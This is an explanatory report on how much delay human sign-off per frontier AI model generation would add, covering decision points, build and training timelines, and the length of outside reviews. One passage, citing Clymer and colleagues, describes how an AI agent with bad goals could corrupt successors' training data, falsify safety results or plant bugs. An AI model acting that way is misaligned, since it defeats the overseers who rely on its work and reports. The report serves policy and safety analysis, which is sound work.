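# The delay cost of human approval once per frontier model generation

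## What would human approval once per model generation involve?

Human approval once per model generation is a proposed rule for companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. Named people would have to give approval before a company took the next large step with a new model, such as starting its main training run or using the finished model to help develop its successor. A generation here means a new frontier model based on a new large training run. Updates to an existing model do not count.

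Scientists from several countries proposed an early version of the rule in 2024, when they met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* states that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and it counts creating new systems of similar or greater ability as self-improvement.

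AI models now do a good part of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

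Critics of a slowdown fear it would lose a race. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted the United States to move "as fast as we can", according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Croucher (2026) draws the same conclusion from the rivalry with China in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*. Giansiracusa, a critic interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, gave a slowdown "zero chance" even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk, who controls a competing developer, would never agree to one.

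Defenders of a sign-off reply that a generation takes months to build, train and test, so one decision should add little delay by comparison. A law that bound every American developer would also address Giansiracusa's point about Musk, but not the one about China. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers the China point by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

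The delay a decision causes depends on when it comes in a model's development and what has to wait for it.

### How a developer makes a generation

The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Cluster buildout. The developer builds or rents a data center, connects it to power and installs the chips. One cluster can serve more than one generation.
2. Small-scale experiments. Researchers train small models to compare data, designs and training methods, and use the results to predict how the large run will turn out.
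3. Pretraining. The new model learns from a very large body of text and other data, mostly by predicting what comes next. This is usually the largest single run.
4. Post-training. Developers turn the pretrained model into a usable one. They train it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well.
5. Testing. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, look for dangerous abilities and for faults in the model's behavior.
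6. Internal deployment. The company's own staff and automated agents start to use the model, including for AI research.
7. Release. Customers and the public get access.

In practice, the stages don't follow a strict order. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that companies' safety policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Companies can also deploy a model internally long before releasing it, as Bodkin and colleagues say Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. And researchers can start small experiments for the next generation while the current one is still in post-training.

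After internal deployment, staff can use the new model to work on the small-scale experiments, code and training data for its successor, so each model can help build the next. A rule about AI systems that improve AI systems has to apply at some point in this cycle.

### Critical path and slack

Suppose a family is refitting its kitchen. The new cabinets take six weeks to arrive, and the fitters can't hang them until an inspector has passed the wiring. The electrician finishes on the day the family orders the cabinets. If the inspector comes in the second week, the inspection causes no delay, because the cabinets haven't arrived yet. If the inspector comes at the end of the eighth week, the fitters start two weeks late.

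In project planning, the critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets the finishing date, so a delay to any of them delays the whole project. With an early inspection, the critical path runs through the delivery of the cabinets and doesn't include the inspection. The six weeks of waiting are slack, which is time in which a review can run without holding anything up. The late inspection overruns the slack by two weeks, and those two weeks are added delay. The inspector may spend an hour in the kitchen in either case, so the added delay depends on when the approval arrives.

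A review of a training run works the same way. Reviewers can study the plan for the run without delaying it while electricians are still powering up the data center. Once the chips are ready and the researchers have settled the design, each further day of review delays the start by a day. Reviewers can only use the earlier period if they have something to review by then, and what they can examine differs a good deal from one stage to the next.

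### Three places for the decision

Waiting for approval before pretraining delays the large run and everything that depends on it. Cluster construction, small-scale experiments, data preparation and work on existing models can continue. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, its research did not stop, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Because the new model does not exist yet, approvers have to judge the plan, the site's security and the record of the previous generation. Amodei had allowed for this in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed that outside evaluators help assess training pipelines and processes as well as completed models.

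If the decision comes before internal deployment, the model already exists, and testers would need access to it while everyone else waited. Staff and agents could not yet use it for general work, above all for research on its successor, though that research could continue with older models. Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

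One reason to stop here is safety. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent with bad goals could corrupt the training data of later models, falsify the results of safety experiments or put bugs into code. Bodkin and colleagues add that flaws in a trained model are expensive to remove, because the developer has to train again, and that nobody may notice them.

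Requiring human approval before release delays sales of a model, but the company can still use it internally and continue work on its successor. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Huang opposes slowing development but accepts some restraint on release. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), he said in an interview that laboratories that cannot control a model should not ship it, and he backed auditors.

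Requiring approval at release is thus the easiest of these options to defend against the charge of losing the race, but it does the least to control AI systems that build AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models that no company had yet released. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent them. The dispute about successor training therefore concerns the two earlier points, before pretraining and before internal deployment.

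### Permission or notice, and who decides

Approval can mean permission or notice. A permission rule requires explicit approval before work proceeds, while a notice rule lets the developer announce a step and proceed unless someone objects by a deadline.

Notice and permission have different effects when a reviewer doesn't respond. Suppose a developer submits its plan for a training run on 1 March, the notice period is 30 days, and the reviewer is short of staff and has not opened the file by May. Under a notice rule, the developer has been free to train since the end of March at the latest. Under a permission rule, it is still waiting, perhaps with a finished cluster. The burden of a slow review therefore falls on the developer under a permission rule and on whoever bears the risk of the unread plan under a notice rule. The IDAIS wording would require permission, because it specifies "explicit"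 approval.

The decision may rest with the company's own board or with an outside body. A board can meet at short notice and have the company's staff explain the model, but it is also responsible for the company's commercial success. METR found companies that intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is less than giving either a veto. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* gives an example of what can go wrong when a company judges its own models. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has crossed its threshold for self-improvement, and in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5 this was the only tracked risk category with no external evaluator.

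IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* relies on outside review, requiring developers to demonstrate to their domestic authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines. An outside body has to gain access and learn how the developer works before it can judge a system. Evaluators who already work inside the company, with roughly an employee's access, would shorten that process. Approval would cover few companies, at least under the thresholds that Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests for its testing rules. Those rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

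The person who approves a model has to understand what they are approving. Clymer and colleagues wrote that the criteria for meaningful human approval were still unclear. They wanted developers to understand how their models are trained and tested, how the safeguards work and what the risk experiments showed. They also wanted developers not to rely on AI systems to assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. They propose audits in which staff explain a piece of their work to independent examiners without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defense. If the staff fail, the affected work stops until they correct the failure.

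Those audits would sample the work all year round rather than once per generation, but they still bear on the approval decision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts training runs and deployment among the high-stakes decisions in AI research, and warns that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions to review in a given time than people do. Signing the approval may take a minute. But if nobody has followed the thousands of smaller choices behind it, either the approval means little or the reviewers must first catch up, which causes the delay.

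### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation on frontier AI. He considers it neither feasible nor desirable to stop or pause development, and wants to slow it enough to steer. Three of his proposals bear directly on approval, and Lifland quotes the wording:

- Companies would have to complete a risk assessment "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". It would cover alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend), monitoring and security.
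- The government could block commercial releases, and also training and deployment inside a company, where these present an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.
- A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not serve to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models during a waiting period. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

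Together, the first two proposals cover all three decision points, but they do not require sign-off. A company meets its assessment duty by completing the assessment, whether or not anyone has approved it, and the government can only say no. As worded, the scheme is closer to notice than to permission, and it would become permission only if the law made training wait for a decision. Another of Amodei's principles comes closer to requiring permission, because it would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls given the current state of risk assessment. He still supports the blocking power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

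The waiting period differs from a sign-off in that its length is set in advance. A 60-day wait ends on day 60 regardless of what anyone has learned about the model, unless the agency uses its discretion to extend it, so the developer can plan other work around that date. A sign-off depends on the approvers' decision, which could take an afternoon or half a year and could be a refusal. If the two run at the same time and reviewers decide within the 60 days, the sign-off adds nothing to the wait.

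Anthropic has begun a shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic regards the trial as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment, and that work on safety and security may use the model from the first day. The restriction is therefore narrower than a ban on internal deployment. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the period. The Straits Times took the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure to keep up.

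What triggers approval also matters. Amodei's waiting period starts with a more capable model, whether or not it comes from a new pretraining run, so a strong enough update could trigger it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed a test of capability, under which developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. A developer could go through several generations without reaching a threshold, or reach two in a single generation. Downes (2026), who quotes them in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks this amounts to no limit at all. In Congress, Ro Khanna has planned a stricter bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, so there would be no self-improving successor to approve until then.

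The simplest case for a small, fixed delay is a calculation by Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would take 84 days in total. Häggström means this as a criticism, since he wants far more delay, but a defender of approvals could use the same figure to show how little delay they add. The calculation counts every day of waiting as a day lost, with no slack and no progress in the meantime, and it assumes the same wait for every generation. That last assumption holds for a fixed waiting period, but it holds for a sign-off only if the reviewers take no longer over the sixth model than over the first.

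## How long does it take to produce a new frontier model?

Whether a wait of 14 or 90 days is short depends on how long a generation takes without it. Developers rarely publish when they start and finish each stage, so any timetable has to combine satellite images of building sites, estimates of training time, executives' remarks and release dates. A model may take half a year or more from the start of pretraining to release, but its developer may still release something new every two months by working on several models at once.

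### Cluster buildout

Building the cluster takes longest. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date the construction of large American data centers. It counts construction time from the first visible land clearing or building work. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after the roof is complete, so many of its dates are approximate.

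Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, roughly the demand of a million American homes. A developer can start training before then, so the table below gives the time to the first large block of chips as well as to a later, larger capacity. The dates come from Epoch AI's entries for *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Meta Hyperion*. The megawatt (MW) figures cover only the computing equipment, not cooling.

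| Site and users | Work began | First large block of chips | Months | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (built by xAI, now used by Anthropic) | April 2024 | September 2024, 139 MW | 4 | 340 MW after 15 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor) | February 2025 | October 2025, 239 MW | 8 | 946 MW after 16 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | May 2024 | September 2025, 103 MW | 16 | 824 MW after 29 months |
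| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic) | February 2024 | June 2025, 398 MW | 16 | 1,037 MW after 32 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (probably OpenAI and Microsoft) | April 2023 | October 2025, 321 MW | 30 | 636 MW after 38 months |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | December 2024 | End of 2028, 1,117 MW (projected) | 48 | 2,064 MW after 60 months (projected) |

Colossus 1, the fastest project, did not need a new shell because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put the chips into a former Electrolux building. Slower projects are often waiting for electricity. Three of Hyperion's buildings were complete by September 2026, but Epoch AI ties Hyperion's opening date to gas plants that the local utility expects to finish at the end of 2028. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for building the shell in most American markets, and cites an industry report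 that puts the average wait for power at four years.

The count also depends on the chosen start date. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024, with seven buildings running seven months later. Epoch AI saw land clearing there in February 2024 and counts 16 months for the same seven buildings. Neither count includes the earlier work of buying land and negotiating for power.

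Construction dates slip, too. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion's first phase in January 2028, almost a year earlier than it does now. It also expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt of total power in July 2026. At the end of that month only half of the campus's eventual computing power was running, and Epoch AI now expects the last two buildings to open around 1 November.

Larger clusters take longer to plan and build. In an essay that uses spending figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity lengthens the lead time by about a year. Lead time here means the time from planning a project for a new model to deploying that model. As spending rises, the developer has to wait for different things:

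- Renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time.
- Buying chips for up to $1 billion takes about half a year.
- Constructing a data center for about $3 billion takes one to two years.
- Constructing a very large site, with its power plant, for $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years.
- At around $300 billion the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

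At the growth rate of the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of computing equipment around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it around 2035. The estimate is rough, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that lead times increase by only four months per tenfold step. The estimate also covers a company's whole stock of chips, and for a year or two a developer can expand its training runs faster than that stock grows by giving them a larger share of the chips it already owns.

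Developers do not have to wait two years for a new cluster before training each generation, because they train on the finished part of a site while builders work on the rest. *GPT 6* (Thompson, 2026), a running log of OpenAI's releases and statements, quotes the company as saying in July 2025 that it had begun early training at Abilene. That was two months before the first building was fully operational. In March 2026, when two of the eight buildings were running, Altman said OpenAI was using the site to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world.

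Developers can also take over a cluster somebody else built. In May 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of Colossus 1 and expected access to more than 300 MW within the month.

### Pretraining

Pretraining has the best-documented durations, at least up to early 2025. Epoch AI lists the following training times for some of the largest models of their day:

- GPT-4 (OpenAI, published March 2023): 95 days
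- Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google, December 2023): 100 days
- Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, July 2024): 89 days
- Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025): 90 days

GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020. Since GPT-4, the largest runs on the list have stayed at about three months, although Grok 3 used about seventeen times as much computation as GPT-4. Developers increased computation by using more and better chips rather than longer runs. Some smaller developers trained for longer. The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-180B took 180 days in 2023 with less than a fifth of GPT-4's computation, so a long run can mean that a developer had few chips.

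Over a longer period, run lengths have clearly grown. Epoch AI finds that training time for notable AI models of all kinds has grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010. For frontier language models, it has grown faster, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI based the frontier estimate on 38 language models released after 2020 that had an estimated training time and were among the five largest by computation when they came out. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, and repeated the fit on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty.

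Epoch AI expects this growth to end at around nine months, because a very long run commits the developer to old methods and old chips. The calculation goes like this. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date, and the longer it waits to start, the more it can get out of each day of training. Call the yearly rate of that improvement *g*. A run of *L* years then produces a total in proportion to

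*L* × e^(−*gL*)

Each day added to the run increases the first factor but reduces the second, because the run must start earlier, with worse methods and chips. The total is largest when *L* = 1/*g*.

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms multiply the value of computation by 3 each year and that better hardware multiplies it by 1.35. *g* is therefore the sum of the natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35, or about 1.40. The ceiling, 1/*g*, is about 0.72 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and faster progress would lower the ceiling. On the 1.4-times trend, frontier runs would reach the ceiling around May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

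The nine-month ceiling is a sensible upper limit on the length of a training run. It doesn't describe how developers decide how long to train, or imply that runs will get that long. The calculation assumes smooth progress, and it leaves out growing budgets because Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run. If run length grows 1.4 times a year and reaches nine months in May 2027, it would have been about four months in early 2025, when Grok 3 took three.

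Only outside estimates are available for 2026. Thompson estimates that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, from roughly January to July 2026. Six months would fit the trend. But a July finish would have left very little time for post-training, because OpenAI was already publishing mathematical results from an internal version of Astra on 1 August. Either pretraining ended earlier than Thompson estimates, or the stages overlapped more than the dates suggest.

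### Post-training and testing

Developers seldom say how long post-training takes. Outsiders can sometimes measure the time between the end of pretraining and release, but that also includes safety testing and any time the company spends waiting for a good moment to launch.

GPT-4 is the best-known case, but it's an old one. According to Thompson's timeline, OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, seven months later.

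A more recent case is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI developed under the codename Spud. In March 2026 Altman told staff that a first phase of the work was over. Palazzolo and Efrati called this phase "initial development" in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relied on the same reporting but called the phase pretraining. It also said Altman expected a very strong model in "a few weeks". OpenAI released the model on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

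That gives a gap of about a month. It may have been longer, since pretraining may have ended before Altman told staff.

Astra was in testing for at least a month. According to news reports that Thompson quotes, testing had begun by 1 August 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Some of that time was unplanned. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after determining that the model could reach the "critical" level for cyberattack abilities in OpenAI's safety framework. Thompson also lists a pause in Astra's reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August.

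OpenAI's o3, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, took longer to reach customers. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024, when the company already had a version good enough to show, and released it almost four months later, on 16 April 2025.

These gaps end at public release, but internal use can start earlier. OpenAI had mathematical results from Astra at least a month before customers had the model. The time available for a sign-off before internal deployment is therefore likely to be shorter than the full gap between pretraining and release.

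### Intervals between releases

The table lists the main releases of three developers from the start of 2024 to early September 2026, and leaves out most of their smaller and cheaper models. All three have released more models since. Most dates come from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which sometimes gives the date of a particular version rather than the model's first announcement.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
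|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May) | Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May version (14 May) |
| July–December 2024 | o1-preview (12 Sep), o1 (17 Dec) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (22 Oct) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, new version (24 Sep), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
| January–June 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), o3 (16 Apr) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 Mar) |
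| July–December 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| January–June 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), **GPT-5.5 (23 Apr)** | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Claude Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May), Claude Fable 5 (9 Jun) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
| July–early September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), **GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep)** | Claude Opus 5 (24 Jul), Claude Fable 5.1 (by 3 Sep) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (21 Jul), Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 Aug) |

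The date for Fable 5.1 is the latest possible one, because *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) compared Fable 5.1's price with Astra's on 3 September.

Bold type marks two models that OpenAI has publicly tied to a new large training run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Spud "a new base" and "a new pre-train" in April 2026, and said it drew on maybe two years of research. OpenAI said it built Astra on its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips. *GPT-6 Astra* also credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra therefore very likely had a new pretraining run, though a "training run" can include later stages.

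For most of the other models, the name and release date do not show whether the model came from a new pretraining run or an update to an earlier one. Version numbers are a poor guide because they are partly a marketing decision. According to a report that Thompson quotes, about a month before Astra's launch OpenAI had not decided whether to call it GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7. Anthropic's and Google's version numbers also do not distinguish new pretraining runs from updates.

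With that caution, whole-number versions have recently come out about once a year. Gizmodo noted that GPT-6 arrived about a year after GPT-5. Anthropic took 15 months to go from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, and nearly 13 more to reach Claude Fable 5. Google took 11 months to go from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro.

Updates come much faster. OpenAI's numbered releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra were eight weeks apart on average, and Claude Opus releases from Opus 4 to Opus 5 were about ten weeks apart. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) describes the short gap before GPT-5.5 as a sign of fierce competition between the laboratories. If Brockman's description is right, however, GPT-5.5 came from a new pretraining run, so a rule that required approval only for such runs would have applied to it but not to an update built on the same base. A rule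 that required approval for every release would also have applied to the models released just before and after GPT-5.5.

### Putting the stages together

GPT-5.5 and Astra were released 19 weeks apart. If Astra's pretraining took at least three months, the length of the earlier large runs, and OpenAI then needed a month of post-training to produce the version behind the August results, pretraining must have started by early April, before GPT-5.5 was on sale. OpenAI was therefore very probably pretraining one generation while it finished and tested the previous one.

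This overlap is limited when one model helps to make the next, because the earlier model must be ready to help first. OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training.

GPT-4 took about ten months from the start of pretraining to release. A model made in 2026 would take about four to eight months, with three to six months of pretraining and one or two months of post-training and testing. This rough estimate rests mainly on OpenAI's models and partly on Thompson's dates. Anthropic's 14-day wait would equal about 6 to 12% of that time, and a 90-day wait would equal from over a third to almost three-quarters of it.

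| Stage | Duration, and when | What can run at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster buildout | 4 to 30 months to the first large block of chips (sites that opened in 2024 and 2025); 48 months projected for Hyperion (2028) | Training on finished parts of the site, and all work at other sites |
| Small-scale experiments | No standard length; maybe two years of research behind GPT-5.5 (2026) | Every stage of the previous generation |
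| Pretraining | About 3 months for the largest documented runs (2023 to early 2025); perhaps 6 months for Astra (2026, Thompson's estimate) | Construction of further buildings, and post-training and testing of the previous generation |
| Post-training and testing, up to release | About 1 month for GPT-5.5 (2026); 7 months for GPT-4 (2022–2023) | Internal use of the new model, and experiments or pretraining for the next generation |
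| Interval between releases | 8 to 10 weeks between numbered versions at OpenAI and Anthropic (2025–2026); 19 weeks between the two OpenAI models tied to new large runs (2026) | Work on several generations |

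## How long would a review take?

No outside board has approved or refused a frontier training run, so nobody has a record of how long the decision takes. The closest evidence comes from outside testers, who usually get about a week with a finished model before its release. American regulators have 30 days to give a first answer on a drug trial or merger, and nuclear regulators can take years. A reasonable middle estimate for a frontier model is four weeks, not counting the time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

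### Outside testing before release

Developers often give early access to a new model to outside testers, including government bodies (the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) and private groups such as METR. The table shows how long they had with models released in 2025 and early 2026. The figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who had an AI model collect them from published documents and then spot-checked the results. For many other models, nobody has disclosed a duration.

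| Model and launch | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
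| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testers were given a median of about a week, which may be less than they needed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and a second version two days later. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the right experiments would take significant time. Anthropic launched the model on schedule, but it would have had to wait if the launch had depended on Apollo's approval.

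These testing arrangements are voluntary, so testers can get no time at all. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

Expert guidance recommends more time than most testers get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5's testers had close to that long.

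Unlike these testers, who report what they found and leave the decision to the developer, a board would also have to weigh the findings and decide. METR did something closer to a board's work in early 2026, when it studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an assessment window of four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Preparing the exercise and writing it up presumably took more time, but METR covered four companies at once.

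### The US government's reviews of June and July 2026

The US government did something close to a sign-off in the summer of 2026, when it held back new Anthropic and OpenAI models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June officials let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Four days later the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both models, ending a block of about two and a half weeks (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

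On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers whom officials had approved. CAISI ran the review, and OpenAI opened the model to everyone 13 days later, on 9 July. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026), it was the first American frontier model to go through a federal review and be cleared for release. The whole process took longer than 13 days because OpenAI and officials were already negotiating before the limited release.

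Both periods include repairs as well as review. Before its models returned, Anthropic added a new classifier that blocks attempts to exploit software flaws, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Sam Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks, and the company sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Nobody has published how the days were divided between examining the models and changing them.

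The law also set no timetable for the reviews. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company without any process. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, read an analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. If Stamos is right, Anthropic lost more than two weeks to a mistake, and the delay could have been longer because the reviews had no deadline.

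Neither case measures a delay to successor training. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from AI Futures Notes, suggests that the limits on Fable 5 may have delayed its use inside Anthropic but did not delay development.

### Developers' own checks before internal use

A developer can check its own model much faster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's tests and risks, describes a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before staff could widely use an early version. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, but Anthropic held back general release for at least 17 more weeks.

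One day is a poor guide to how long an outside board would need. Anthropic's staff already knew how they had trained the model, and they could watch its behavior during training. Outsiders would normally have to start by reading the documents and arranging access.

Evaluators embedded in the company could skip much of that. They could test unfinished versions of a model and have most of their report ready by the end of training. Amodei reports that some embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, encourages similar steps across the industry.

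### Deadlines in current AI rules

Few AI rules give a reviewer a deadline, because few require anybody's approval. These are the main time limits in the United States and the European Union:

- **US executive order, June 2026.** Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out any mandatory license or preclearance. The White House had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*.
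- **White House Accord.** Its dates concern the setting up of oversight and don't limit how long anyone may take over a model. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).
- **State laws.** California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from the start of 2027. Under both laws the developer can release the model once it has published the report.
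- **EU AI Act.** A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the Act's computing threshold. It must also assess and reduce the risks, but it does not need the Commission's approval to train or sell the model.

The 30-day limit in the executive order is the most relevant to a sign-off because it shows how long the US government thought it could reasonably ask developers to wait. According to Mondaq's article, taking part in the testing could become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The government finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

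Some proposals include much longer waiting periods, unrelated to how long a review takes. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, for AI research, companies should use only AI models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

### China's registration of AI services

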